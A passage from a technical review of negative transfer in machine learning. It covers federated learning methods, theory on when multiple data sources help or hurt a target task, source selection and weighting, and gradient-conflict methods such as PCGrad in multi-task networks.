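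Mueller and Street also tested the same collection of models with equal weights. In the most uneven CIFAR-10 setting, equal weighting scored 41.4 and harmed 98 per cent of clients, while the router scored 89.6 and harmed 3 per cent. Because the models were the same, almost all of the harm from equal weighting came from how the clients combined them. Many of the models had not been trained on some of the classes a given client needed, and made confident but wrong predictions about them. On DomainNet, where every client had examples of every class, equal weighting beat local training by 8.9 points.

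The remaining losses come from images that the local model got right but the federated method gets wrong. On DomainNet, FML corrected 12.6 per cent of test images that the local model got wrong, but introduced errors on 8.6 per cent that the local model got right. FedDES corrected 17.6 per cent and introduced errors on 6.4 per cent. FedDES probably does better partly because it keeps the local model unchanged, so the router can fall back on it.

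This requires every client to receive every other client's full model and run all of them on each new input, which would be impractical for a million phones.

Nguyen, Wang and Ku (2026), in *FedeKD*, instead keep a shared model but limit its influence. Each client has a private model and a smaller one that it shares, and the server averages the small models. The averaged model then helps to train the private one, with a weight on each example of

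$$\frac{1}{1+e^{z}}$$

where $z$ measures how strongly the two models disagree about that example compared with others in the same batch. The private model therefore learns less from the shared one where they disagree most.

FedeKD was tested on six image datasets, each divided among six clients. On CIFAR-10 with very uneven classes, federated averaging lowered the clients' average accuracy by 55 percentage points compared with local training, while FedeKD lowered it by 0.3. On FashionMNIST, the worst-affected client lost 77 points with federated averaging and 2 with FedeKD. Removing FedeKD's weights made the drops in accuracy substantially larger, so the weights account for much of the improvement.

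The losses from plain averaging may be unusually large here because training lasted only five rounds and a client with only a few classes can do very well with a local model that never predicts the others. FedeKD also gave clients little reason to join. In 11 of its 12 classification settings, average accuracy was still slightly below that of local training. On the two datasets that required predicting a number, it reduced the average error in five of six settings, but mostly by much less than the variation between runs.

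### Good clients who leave

The clients discussed so far do worse because their data differ from the others' or because they already have plenty. A client with good data can also do worse if others contribute bad data and nobody can tell. Capitaine, Boursier and colleagues (2024) show in *Unravelling in Collaborative Learning* that this can make a collaboration collapse.

In their model, all the clients want to do well on the same target, but their data represent it with different degrees of accuracy. For client $j$, the mismatch is

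$$\theta_j = \sup_{g}\,\lvert R_j(g) - R_0(g)\rvert$$

Client $j$'s mismatch, $\theta_j$, is the largest gap, over all the models $g$ under consideration, between the expected loss on the client's data and the expected loss on the target. Noisy sensors or an unrepresentative population could make it large. Collecting samples costs money, and clients judge a model by a guarantee on its error. This guarantee improves with more samples and worsens as $\theta_j$ grows. For a joint model, it depends on the average mismatch of everyone's samples.

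If a coordinator knew every $\theta_j$, the best plan would be for all clients to join but only those with the best data to contribute. The coordinator could ask for fewer samples from the contributors with better data, because they gain less from the joint model and would otherwise leave.

If the coordinator has to rely on what clients report, every contributor has a reason to claim the best possible data. They all then have to supply the same number of samples, and a client whose data are better than average does better alone. Suppose three clients have mismatches of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.05. The average is 0.033, so the client with 0.01 leaves. The average of the other two is 0.045, so the client with 0.04 leaves too. Capitaine and colleagues prove that whenever no client would gain by changing its decision alone, the group is either empty or contains only the client with the worst data. Economists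 describe the same process in the used-car market, where buyers who can't recognise a good car won't pay enough for one, so the owners of good cars stop selling.

Payments between clients could prevent this. Capitaine and colleagues also propose a method without payments, in which the coordinator requests a few samples from each client and estimates $\theta_j$ from them. For a task with two classes, the coordinator reverses the labels on the client's samples, mixes them with a small sample from the target and trains a classifier on the mixture. If the client's data agree with the target, the reversed labels contradict the target's labels and no classifier can fit both, so a good fit means that the client's original labels conflict with the target's.

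The coordinator then uses its own estimates to decide how many samples to request, so clients gain nothing by exaggerating. With high probability, full participation is stable, meaning that no single client would do better by leaving. Several clients might still gain by leaving together, and the method works only if the coordinator starts with some trustworthy data from the target.

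## Many sources and no knowledge of which ones help

A learner can avoid negative transfer by ignoring harmful sources, but first it has to identify them. With two or three sources, it can train with and without each one and compare the results on held-out target data. With $M$ sources there are $2^M$ possible subsets, more than a million for 20 sources. If a learner compares that many on a small held-out set, some bad subsets will do well by chance.

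*A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) proves that for some large collections of sources, no method can tell from the data which sources are good, even though every task has the same correct answers.

### Tasks that share a best classifier

Suppose many orchards use a firmness reading to sort apples into ripe and unripe, and the best cut-off is the same at every orchard. The orchards differ in how many of their apples are close to the cut-off and in how reliably their staff label the apples. Hanneke and Kpotufe study a general version of this, in which each task has two possible labels and the same classifier is the best available for every source and the target. There are $M$ sources with $n$ examples each, and $n_T$ target examples, where $n_T$ may be zero.

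They measure relevance by the transfer exponent. A source has exponent $\rho$ if every classifier $h$ under consideration satisfies

$$E_T(h) \le C\,E_S(h)^{1/\rho}$$

Here $E_S(h)$ and $E_T(h)$ are the excess risks on the source and the target, and $C$ is a constant. With exponent 1, the two risks shrink together. With exponent 2, an excess risk of 1 per cent on the source guarantees only that the excess risk on the target is at most about 10 per cent.

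In the orchard example, suppose that every label is correct and that the target's apples are evenly spread around the cut-off. A source with the same even spread has exponent $\rho = 1$. In another orchard, apples become rarer towards the cut-off, with a density proportional to the distance from it. A cut-off that is too high by $\tau$ then misclassifies a share of the target's apples proportional to $\tau$ and a share of this orchard's apples proportional to $\tau^2$, so the exponent is 2. A single source with $n$ examples is about as useful as $n^{1/\rho}$ target examples, so 10,000 apples from this orchard are about as useful as 100 from the target. When the target is instead used as a source for this orchard, the exponent is 1, so the target's data helps the orchard more than the orchard's data helps the target.

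A parameter $\beta$ between 0 and 1 describes the label noise. With $m$ examples of the target task itself, the best achievable excess risk is about

$$m^{-1/(2-\beta)}$$

The case $\beta = 1$ covers tasks where the correct label is always more likely than the wrong one by at least a fixed margin, and the risk then falls as $1/m$. At $\beta = 0$ the noise is unrestricted, and the risk falls only as $1/\sqrt{m}$.

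### Harm from a source with the right answers

Even a single source that shares the target's best classifier can make a pooled model fail on the target. Hanneke and Kpotufe construct a source and a target for which pooling gives an expected excess risk of at least 1/4 on the target, while training on the target alone gives an excess risk that goes to zero as the number of target examples, $n_T$, grows. In the noisiest case, $\beta = 0$, pooling fails this way when the source has at least $8n_T^2$ examples. The same pooled model does well on the source, so the best way to combine two datasets depends on which one is the target.

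Suppose, for example, that only one kind of apple is hard to classify. The target has 100 correctly labelled examples of it, and the source has 80,000 examples whose labels are correct barely more than half the time. Chance typically gives one of the two labels a surplus of about 280 in the source. When the two sets are combined, the wrong label therefore has the majority about 36 per cent of the time, whereas the target data alone would always give the right answer.

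This is the same problem as the cheap scale, and giving the source a lower weight would solve it. With any fixed number of sources, a learner can achieve the best rate without knowing the exponents. At $\beta = 1$, even pooling nearly achieves that rate, whichever task is the target.

### What a ranking of the sources is worth

Now suppose there are many sources and the learner knows their exponents. It can sort the datasets from the lowest exponent to the highest, with the target's own data at exponent 1, and use only the first $t$. Apart from logarithmic factors, the best possible guarantee is

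$$\min_t\ N_t^{-1/((2-\beta)\bar\rho_t)}$$

where $N_t$ is the number of examples in the first $t$ datasets and $\bar\rho_t$ is their average exponent, weighted by size. Each added source increases $N_t$, which improves the guarantee, but it can also increase $\bar\rho_t$, which weakens it.

For example, suppose $\beta = 0$ and every source has 100 examples. A hundred sources have exponent 1 and ten thousand have exponent 3. Ignoring constants, the guarantee is 0.01 with only the hundred good sources and about 0.098 with all of them. The best choice is to discard 99 per cent of the data, even though every source has the same best classifier as the target.

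The learner needs only the order of the exponents, not their values. For each $t$, it pools the first $t$ datasets and keeps every classifier whose error on that pool is not clearly higher than the lowest error. It then returns any classifier kept for every $t$. The shared best classifier is very probably kept each time, so there is very probably at least one to return. The returned classifier was kept for the best $t$, so it has the guarantee for that $t$, without the learner identifying which $t$ is best. Swapping two sources with similar exponents does little harm, and neither does misordering sources that all belong inside the best pool or all belong outside it.

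### Why the data may not supply the ranking

Without a ranking, the benefit can disappear entirely. Hanneke and Kpotufe's theorem covers any $\beta$ below 1 and any number of examples per source below $2/\beta - 1$. If there are enough sources, a learner with the ranking can make its excess risk as small as it likes, but no learner without the ranking can guarantee better than a constant times

$$n_T^{-1/(2-\beta)}$$

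This is the rate for the target data alone. A learner without the ranking can still avoid harm by ignoring every source, but it then loses the benefit of the good ones.

The proof uses a few good sources and a very large number of poor ones. All $n$ examples from a good source show the one input that matters, with the right label. A poor source rarely includes this input, and labels it almost at random when it does. Occasionally, though, a poor source produces $n$ examples of this input that all have the wrong label. This dataset looks exactly like one a good source would produce if the opposite label were correct.

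A simplified version of this has 100 good sources and a million poor ones, each giving three labels, and the poor sources choose every label by tossing a coin. About 250,000 poor sources will be unanimous by chance, meaning their three labels agree, and they will split roughly evenly between the two answers. The difference between the two sides is typically about 500, so the 100 good sources rarely change which side is larger. Choosing the answer with more unanimous sources is the best possible rule, but it is wrong about 42 per cent of the time, whereas someone who could identify one good source would need only one of its labels to find the answer.

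With ten labels per source, only about 2,000 of the million poor sources would have unanimous labels, and the same rule would be wrong about 1 per cent of the time. Raising the error back to 42 per cent would take 128 million poor sources.

The theorem's conditions follow the same logic. The random difference between the two sides grows with the square root of the number of unanimous poor datasets, and it has to exceed the number of good sources. This leads to the requirement

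$$M_{\text{poor}}^{(2-(n+1)\beta)/(2-\beta)} \ge C\,2^{15n}\,M_{\text{good}}^2$$

The exponent on the left is positive only if $n$ is below $2/\beta - 1$, so the result covers up to 18 examples per source at $\beta = 0.1$ but only two at $\beta = 0.5$. The number of poor sources also has to grow exponentially with $n$.

### Larger datasets and still more sources

Hanneke and Kpotufe left open whether larger datasets would let a learner compare and rank the sources. Hanneke and Xu (2026), in *When More Data Doesn't Help*, show that size alone is not enough. In their construction the good sources are noisy too, so they never produce the perfect datasets that would give them away. The impossibility then holds for any number of examples per source, provided that the number of sources is at least

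$$n^{\,n\beta/(1-\beta)}$$

With $\beta = 0.5$ and ten examples per source, this is ten billion sources. Knowing which ones were good would improve the guarantee by a factor of at least 13, ignoring constants.

No real project has ten billion sources. At the other extreme, if all sources are the same size and their number grows no faster than a power of $\log n$, pooling them comes close to the best rate. Hanneke and Xu leave open what happens between these extremes, where most projects fall. The theorems rule out a method that works for every collection of sources, but a team with fifty datasets may still be able to find the good ones.

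They also show that pooling, which is nearly the best choice for a learner without a ranking in their main construction, fails in a simpler problem. Suppose one source labels the important input correctly 90 per cent of the time, 999 others label it at random with even odds, and each source has 100 examples. The good source provides about 80 more correct labels than wrong ones. Chance typically produces an imbalance of over 300 labels, in either direction, across the other sources combined, so the pooled answer is wrong about 40 per cent of the time.

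Looking at each source separately makes the problem easy. A surplus of 80 is eight times what chance typically produces in 100 labels, and even the most extreme of the 999 other sources would rarely reach a surplus of 40. For each source, Hanneke and Xu's method keeps the classifiers that are not clearly worse than the best one on that source, then returns a classifier that it kept for every source. In problems like this one, its error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, while the error of pooling does not shrink if the number of sources grows as fast as $n$.

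### Estimators that limit the damage

Learners can do more if they can assume something about how the tasks differ and have some target data to check against. *Transfer Learning for High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Li, Cai and Li, 2022) introduced Trans-Lasso, a method for regressions with a great many inputs, only a few of which matter. It assumes that the coefficients of a useful source differ from the target's by a small total amount. It first fits one model to the combined data, then corrects that model with the target data.

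When nobody knows which sources are useful, Trans-Lasso ranks them by their estimated difference from the target. It fits a model for each of several cut-offs in the ranking, including one that uses no sources, and combines these models according to their performance on held-out target data. The combined model's error is about that of the best individual model plus a term that grows only with the logarithm of the number of models, so useless sources can do only limited damage.

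Duan and Wang, in *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (2023), protect every task at once. In the simplest version, each task $i$ has its own parameters $\theta_i$, and the learner minimises

$$\sum_i \big[\,L_i(\theta_i) + \lambda\,\lVert \theta_i - z\rVert\,\big]$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on the task's own data, $z$ is a shared centre and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull towards it. The distance is not squared, so the pull never exceeds $\lambda$, however far away a task is.

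The hospitals' average lengths of stay from the previous section show the effect. Suppose the centre is 5 days, $\lambda$ is 0.7 and the loss is half the squared distance from the hospital's own average. The estimate for a hospital with an average of 5.4 days moves all the way to 5, as if the hospital had pooled its data. The estimate for a hospital with an average of 12 moves only to 11.3. If the penalty were half the squared distance from the centre, it would move to 8.5.

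Duan and Wang set $\lambda$ in proportion to the error that a task would have if it learned alone. The penalty can then add at most about that much error, so each task's error stays within a constant factor of what it would be alone. The method assumes that most tasks have similar parameters, but a small share can be completely unrelated without spoiling the results for the rest.

*Learning from Similar Linear Representations* (Tian, Gu and Feng, 2025) extends this protection to shared representations. It assumes that each task's coefficients depend on a few directions, that these directions are similar but not identical across most tasks, and that the remaining tasks may be outliers. Tian and colleagues prove that their methods beat separate training when the directions are similar enough and outliers are few. Otherwise, the methods still match its error rate.

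All these guarantees hold only up to constant factors, so a task can still do somewhat worse by joining. For example, the 12-day hospital does worse if its own average was correct. The protection also depends on falling back on the target's own data, which helps little if the target has only a few labels.

### Predicting harm from trial runs

These guarantees mostly concern regression and similar models. For neural networks, Li, Nguyen and Zhang (2023), in *Identification of Negative Transfers in Multitask Learning Using Surrogate Models*, measure the effect of some subsets of sources and predict the rest. They train a network with hard parameter sharing on the target and a small random subset $S$ of the sources, and record its loss $f(S)$ on held-out target examples. After repeating this for many subsets, they fit a linear model

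$$g(S) = \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i$$

by least squares. The score $\theta_i$ is low if subsets containing source $i$ tend to do well on the target. The learner keeps the sources with scores below a threshold, which it chooses using held-out target data, and trains a final model on them.

In one experiment, Li and colleagues predicted whether people in one US state earned more than \$50,000 a year, with the other 50 state-level datasets in the census data available as sources. They trained 400 models with five sources each, so each source appeared in about 40 models, usually with different partners. Varying the partners matters because a source that helps on its own may add nothing, or do harm, alongside others.

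The fitted model can also predict whether a new subset will beat training on the target alone. These predictions had an average F1 score of 0.82 for four target states and 0.8 for ten targets in text classification and language understanding. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases found, and a perfect score is 1. Across 16 targets, the rank correlation between predicted and actual performance averaged 0.8.

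The computing time goes mainly into training the trial models. Li and colleagues needed at most eight for each source, so the time grows in proportion to the number of sources instead of doubling with each new one. The largest case took 145 hours on one graphics processor. On two text datasets, they saved time by training each trial model on 40 per cent of the data for 20 per cent of the usual passes. This cut the time from 38 hours to about 3 on one dataset and from 31 to about 4 on the other, and the final scores fell by less than half a point.

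The next table shows results on text datasets whose sources are automatic labelling rules, many of them unreliable. The scores are percentages, with F1 for CDR and accuracy for the others.

| Dataset | Sources | All sources | Selected sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youtube | 10 | 94.7 | 97.5 |
| TREC | 68 | 64.1 | 81.8 |
| CDR | 33 | 58.2 | 61.2 |
| Chemprot | 26 | 53.4 | 57.5 |
| Semeval | 164 | 89.0 | 93.5 |

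On Semeval, the method kept 160 of the 164 rules, so a few very noisy rules seem to have caused most of the damage. For the census and language tasks, it usually kept only three or four sources. On five language tasks with 24 possible sources each, training with the selected sources beat training on the target alone by an average of 5.5 points, whereas training with all the sources did worse than the target alone on some tasks.

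Li and colleagues prove that, given enough data and trial runs, the scores separate good sources from bad ones in a linear regression where the good ones have coefficients closer to the target's. Why a linear model works so well for neural networks remains unexplained. The linear model assigns each source a fixed effect, so it misses cases where two sources are useful only together or where one makes the other redundant. It also doesn't measure how evenly the chosen sources cover the shared directions. Adding a term for every pair would capture some of this, but the number of trial runs would then grow with the square of the number of sources.

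An alternative that takes less computation is to test sources one at a time or to compare the tasks' gradients during training. In the census experiments, predictions from such one-source scores were much less accurate. Li and colleagues also trained a model on each of the 1,225 possible pairs of sources, and the subsets they had selected did better than the best pair in five of six states.

### How much of each source to use

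A learner can also take part of a source instead of all or none of it. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Data Efficient Multi-Source Transfer Learning*, calculate the best amount for models with $d$ parameters. With $n_T$ target examples and $m$ source examples, the expected error is approximately

$$\frac{d}{2}\left[\frac{1}{n_T+m} + \frac{m^2}{(n_T+m)^2}\,t\right]$$

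Here $t$ is the average squared difference per parameter between source and target, with more weight on differences that have a larger effect on predictions. The two terms in the brackets are variance and bias, as in Yang and colleagues' regressions. If $n_T t$ is at most 0.5, the learner should use the whole source. Otherwise, the best amount is

$$m = \frac{n_T}{2n_T t - 1}$$

or the whole source if it is smaller than this.

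With several sources, the bias depends on the weighted average of their differences from the target, so opposite differences can cancel out. If one source's parameters are too high and another's too low by the same amount, the learner can use a lot of both, although using a lot of either alone would do harm. Scoring each source separately would not reveal this cancellation.

The practical version, OTQMS, first trains a model on each source, then repeatedly recalculates the amounts while training the target model. Zhang and colleagues tested it on DomainNet and on Office-Home, another collection of images in several styles, with ten labelled target images per class. Average accuracy on DomainNet was 16.7 per cent with the target alone, 54.3 per cent with all the source data and 55.8 per cent with OTQMS. On Office-Home, the figures were 45.2, 77.2 and 78.2 per cent. The sources were very useful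 even without selection, so the further gains in average accuracy from OTQMS show better use of helpful data, not the removal of negative transfer. On DomainNet, OTQMS also reduced the number of training samples by 48 per cent and training time by 35 per cent.

A follow-up by some of the same researchers changes the recommendation. Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Optimization of Source Weights and Transfer Quantities in Multi-Source Transfer Learning*, let the learner choose both the number of source examples and their weight, and prove that using every example is then always best. The reason is easiest to see with one source. If each of its $m$ examples has weight $w$, the bracket in the error formula becomes

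$$\frac{n_T + w^2 m}{(n_T + wm)^2} + \frac{(wm)^2}{(n_T+wm)^2}\,t$$

If the learner doubles the number of source examples and halves their weight, $wm$ stays the same, and so does the bias. But $w^2m$ halves, so the variance falls. The table gives the value of the bracket for 100 target examples, 1,000 available source examples and $t = 0.02$.

| Use of the source | Relative error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0100 |
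| All 1,000 examples at full weight | 0.0174 |
| The best number at full weight, about 33 | 0.0088 |
| All 1,000 examples with a weight of 0.048 | 0.0068 |

Discarding 967 examples turns a harmful source into a useful one, but keeping them all at a low weight is better still.

Both approaches require the value of $t$, but random errors in the fitted models make the tasks look more different than they are. With 100 target examples, estimating $t$ by comparing separately fitted models would give about 0.031 on average instead of the true 0.02, so the learner would rely too little on the source. In a large network, the learner also has to approximate how much each parameter matters for predictions.

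Distinguishing patterns that sources share from those specific to one source is still hard in general. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a review of progress and open problems, discusses this difficulty for sources that differ in scale, noise and quality and overlap only partly. Having many variables and few examples makes the problem worse, as do missing records, privacy rules and limits on communication.

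The review also raises the question of whether statisticians can refine the minimax framework, since many different methods are optimal under it. Even a minimax-optimal method, such as Yang and colleagues' rule for pooling or discarding a source, can produce negative transfer.

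## Conflicting gradients in multi-task networks

Two compatible tasks might still hurt each other's performance because of how the network is trained. If their gradients push the shared parameters in opposite directions, training could end in a poor compromise even though the same network could have learned both tasks. A better training procedure would then prevent the harm without discarding any data, whereas choosing among sources assumes that some of them are bad for the target.

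### Removing the conflict from a training step

At each training step, the training program computes the gradient of the loss, a list of how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. It then moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. In multi-task training, each task has its own gradient for the shared parameters, and the program normally uses their sum.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, say that two gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ conflict when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, which makes its cosine negative:

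$$\cos\varphi = \frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\lVert g_1\rVert\,\lVert g_2\rVert} < 0$$

A small step that follows one task's gradient then raises the other task's loss. Their method, PCGrad, removes from each gradient the part that points against the other:

$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\lVert g_2\rVert^2}\,g_2$$

It does the same for $g_2$, adds the results and follows the sum. Gradients that don't conflict stay as they are.

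Suppose two tasks share two parameters and have gradients $g_1 = (6, 2)$ and $g_2 = (-1, 1)$. Then $g_1\cdot g_2 = -4$ and the cosine is about −0.45, so the gradients conflict. Projection changes them to $(4, 4)$ and $(-0.4, 1.2)$. The changes in the losses predicted from the slopes, for a step size of 0.01, are shown below.

| Step follows | Direction | Task 1 | Task 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
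| Plain sum | (5, 3) | −0.360 | +0.020 | −0.340 |
| PCGrad | (3.6, 5.2) | −0.320 | −0.016 | −0.336 |

The plain sum makes task 2 worse, while PCGrad improves both tasks. However, the total loss falls slightly less with PCGrad, because the plain sum is the direction in which the total falls fastest.

Yu and colleagues expect conflicting gradients to do harm only when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss curves sharply. A gradient gives the slope only at the current point. If the loss curves sharply, a full-sized step lowers the loss of the task with the larger gradient by less than the slope predicts and raises the other task's loss by more. Yu and colleagues prove that, for two tasks, one PCGrad step gives a total loss at least as low as an ordinary gradient step does if the conflict, the difference in size, the curvature and the step size are all large enough.

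PCGrad's most striking results came from Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. It learned all ten tasks in the smaller set and about 70 per cent of those in a set of fifty, while an ordinary shared network learned fewer than half in each. Separate networks for each task eventually did as well as PCGrad, but needed about 2 million more training samples for the ten tasks and 15 million more for the fifty. On 20 image-classification tasks, PCGrad reached 71 per cent accuracy, compared with 67.7 per cent for separate networks.

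With more than two tasks, PCGrad projects each gradient against the others in random order. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that the random order is important for good results, and takes this as a sign that removing the conflicting part of a gradient is not always right.

### Training vision tasks in every combination

Another approach is to give conflicting tasks separate networks. In *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019) trained a network for each of the 31 possible combinations of five vision tasks, using about 4 million images of building interiors. The tasks were labeling objects, estimating depth, estimating surface orientation, finding distinctive points and finding edges.

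The table shows how the loss of a small shared network compared with that of separate networks. Negative numbers mean that sharing was worse.

| Tasks sharing a network | Against separate networks of the same size each | Against separate networks with the same total computation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −7.6% | −1.2% |
| 3 | −7.2% | +4.2% |
| 4 | −10.7% | +4.9% |
| 5 | −19.0% | +0.3% |

The middle column matches the definition of negative transfer, because the networks differ only in their tasks. The last column matters to someone with a fixed amount of computing power, such as the designer of a self-driving car.

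Some tasks helped others without benefiting themselves. In the small network, adding surface orientation improved each of the other four tasks, by 6.2 per cent on average, but orientation itself became 4.8 per cent worse. One of the best arrangements under a limited budget therefore trained orientation in two shared networks to help the other tasks, but took the orientation predictions from a third network trained only on that task.

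Standley and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a network about four times as large. The effects of pairing tasks had almost no correlation with those in the small network (0.08). They also didn't correlate with how well the same tasks transferred when a network learned one after the other. The images and labels were the same in both networks, so the data alone can't determine these effects. Some of the difference may be noise, since the researchers did not tune the training settings. With only 5 per cent of the images, most tasks did worse when paired, although people usually expect sharing to help most when data are scarce.

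### Grouping tasks by their effect on each other

Training every combination is impractical for more than a few tasks. Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, train all the tasks together once and measure how a step for one task changes the loss of another. The affinity of task $i$ for task $j$ is

$$Z_{i\to j} = 1 - \frac{L_j(\text{after a step for task } i)}{L_j(\text{before it})}$$

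A positive affinity means the step for task $i$ also lowered task $j$'s loss. In the numerical example, a step for task 1 alone would raise task 2's loss by 0.04. If that loss was 1 before the step, the affinity is −0.04. A step for task 2 would also raise task 1's loss by 0.04, but if that loss was 4, the affinity is only −0.01.

Fifty and colleagues average these values over training, discard the jointly trained network and choose the groups with the highest total affinity. For a group of three or more, they average the affinities of its pairs. They then train one network per group. On the same collection of building interiors, the method reduced test loss by 10.0 per cent compared with training all the tasks together, and was 11.6 times faster than a leading alternative for choosing groups. Grouping also beat PCGrad, although the two can be combined.

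The method uses short-term effects to predict the result of a full training run. Fifty and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, higher affinity leads to more progress in a single step, but they also construct simple examples where the task with higher affinity is the worse partner. *Scalable Multitask Learning Using Gradient-based Estimation of Task Affinity* (2024) estimates the effects of larger groups of tasks directly. Its method trains one model on all the tasks, then uses that model's gradients to approximate the loss for each combination without training on it. The paper applies this to seven datasets, including one for fine-tuning language models to follow instructions.

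### A weighted sum does as well

PCGrad's step in the numerical example can be written as

$$(3.6,\ 5.2) = 1.1\,g_1 + 3\,g_2$$

The projection has therefore done nothing more than change the weights of the two tasks. Kurin and colleagues prove that this is always so. PCGrad multiplies each task's gradient by some number of at least 1, which can change from step to step. If those numbers stay roughly constant, a developer could get the same result by choosing fixed weights $w_i$ at the start and minimising

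$$w_1L_1 + w_2L_2 + \dots + w_KL_K$$

Xin and colleagues compared PCGrad and four other multi-task training methods with fixed task weights by training networks to translate English into French and Chinese. They varied the share of French examples from 10 to 90 per cent and plotted the loss on one language against the loss on the other. The curve shows the best trade-offs that fixed weights can achieve. The five methods, all with tuned learning rates, only reached points on that curve. In most runs, the task weights these methods assigned hardly changed during training.

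When the second language was Romanian, which had about 610,000 examples compared with 41 million for French, fixed weights of about 0.3 and 0.7 gave the best test results on both languages at once. The special methods ended up with nearly equal weights and did significantly worse.

Computing a separate gradient for each task also slowed training from about 12 steps per second to 5. Xin and colleagues got better results from the same computing time by making the network four times as deep, which improved the whole trade-off curve. Limited capacity may therefore account for some of the interference.

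Kurin and colleagues summed the task losses with every weight fixed at 1 and added standard protections against overfitting, such as penalising large parameters and randomly switching off units during training. They compared this plain sum with special multi-task methods on pairs of handwritten digits, 40 yes-or-no questions about photographs of celebrities (CelebA), street scenes (Cityscapes) and the Meta-World robot tasks. No special method was consistently better. PCGrad, one of these methods, took about 35 times as long as the plain sum on CelebA. On the fifty robot tasks, it took more than a week, while the plain sum took 15 hours.

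The robot result contradicts what Yu and colleagues found. Kurin and colleagues stabilised the plain method by storing more past experience, penalising large parameters and putting the tasks' rewards on a common scale. It then did about as well as PCGrad on ten tasks, and the difference on fifty was not significant. Much of PCGrad's original advantage may therefore have come from a weak baseline.

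They also tested the special methods on a network with no protection against overfitting. On CelebA, the plain sum and most of the special methods quickly brought each task's training loss close to its minimum, so conflict wasn't stopping the network from fitting its data. The special methods delayed overfitting, much as a penalty on large parameters does. One of them, GradDrop, deletes parts of gradients whose signs disagree, but deleting parts at random, regardless of sign, gave almost the same results.

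Neither study shows that negative transfer is rare, because a shared network can match PCGrad and still do worse than separate networks.

### A defence of gradient methods

Defenders of gradient methods can reply that these tests miss the cases where the methods should help. Yu and colleagues predicted harm only when conflict coincides with unequal gradients and high curvature. If minimizing the plain sum of the losses already brings each one close to its minimum, PCGrad has no obstacle to remove. When they examined training most closely, on two robot tasks, the gradients usually met the condition on conflict and size until the network began to learn the harder task, and less often after that. Such a brief obstacle could determine whether a network learns a task but barely affect the average conflict over a whole run.

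Fixed weights may also be unable to reach some of the best trade-offs between tasks. Any minimum of a weighted sum of the task losses is a best trade-off, meaning that no other setting of the parameters improves one task without hurting another. But some choice of weights is guaranteed to reach each such trade-off only if the losses are convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), and the losses of neural networks are not.

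Searching for weights also takes a lot of compute. Nine values cover a pair of languages fairly well, but trying every combination of three weights for each of 40 tasks would require about $10^{19}$ training runs. PCGrad adds no settings to tune.

The last point is weaker because Kurin and colleagues found that equal weights did no worse than the special methods with 40 and 50 tasks. They accept that equal weights may do worse on some problems, and that some special methods might benefit from more tuning than they could do. Gradient methods may still be useful for particular training problems, but their results don't support the idea that conflict is the usual cause of negative transfer.

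### Conflict without harm

In *ForkMerge*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) directly tested the link between gradient conflict and harm. They used either the paintings or the quick drawings in DomainNet as the target task and combined all its other picture styles into one extra task. They took one joint training step from the same partly trained network for each of several weights on the extra task, from 1/16 to 1. Each time, they recorded the angle between the two tasks' gradients and the change in accuracy on held-out target images.

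Gradient conflict was not strongly correlated with harm to the target task, and the harm was sometimes worse when the gradients agreed closely. Jiang and colleagues then replaced the extra task with weight decay, a common penalty that pulls all parameters towards zero. Its gradient often conflicts with the target's because it works against fitting the training data, but this can also improve accuracy on new data. A conflicting task may help in the same way, by preventing the network from fitting noise in the target's training examples.

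One step is a limited test, since its effect could disappear or grow later in training. Jiang and colleagues therefore also trained with different weights and looked for something that tracked the harm better. With weight $\lambda$ on the extra task, a share $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ of the training mixture effectively comes from that task. They measured the shift between this mixture and the target's test data by

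$$1 - \text{average confidence in the top answer}$$

for a model trained on the mixture and tested on target images. For paintings, the shift first fell and then rose as the weight increased, while the effect on accuracy was first positive and then negative. For quick drawings, the shift rose steadily and the extra task did harm at every weight.

This fits the view that harm depends on how the training data differ from the target. But a model that does badly on some images tends to be unsure about them, so the measure of shift partly reflects the harm it is supposed to explain. The result for quick drawings differs from Yang and colleagues' results for linear regression, where some small weight on the source always helps. Perhaps a smaller weight than those tested would have helped here too.

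The ForkMerge method uses target accuracy instead of gradient angles to decide how much to share. It regularly makes two copies of the network, trains one on the target task alone and the other on both tasks, and then takes a weighted average of their parameters. It uses held-out target data to set the weights, and the jointly trained copy can get a weight of zero if joint training did harm. ForkMerge did better than earlier methods on several benchmarks.

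### Harm that appears early in training

If conflicting gradients prevent a network from reaching a low training loss, the harm should appear late in training, when a network trained on a single task would still be improving. *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* checked this by comparing networks at the same training loss instead of at the end of training. The comparison covered five groups of tasks, including CelebA, Cityscapes and a set of eight language tasks, with three runs of each network.

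The FashionMNIST experiment used half of the pictures as the target task and the other half, with correct or shuffled labels, as the second task. The second task's data improved accuracy on the target with correct labels and reduced it with shuffled labels. Both effects were visible when the training loss was still more than a thousand times its final value, and they lasted for the rest of training. The other groups showed the same pattern for tasks with large gains or losses. Joint training usually stopped at a higher training loss, but the difference in test accuracy had appeared long before then.

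The paper then considered three other features of training that could explain the difference. These were sharpness (how quickly the loss rises when the parameters change slightly), how much gradients vary between examples, and how sensitive the network's predictions are to its parameters early in training. Researchers had linked all three to accuracy on new data in single-task networks. But in the FashionMNIST experiment, both second tasks, including the one that lowered accuracy, improved these measures compared with single-task training.

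Finally, the paper varied the other tasks to change how much conflict a target task faced. More conflict was associated with worse training measures, but had little or no correlation with accuracy on new data. Gradient conflict thus makes the training loss harder to minimise, but is a poor guide to whether a source helps the target. These experiments show that the harm starts early, but they don't identify its cause.

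### When gradients can predict harm

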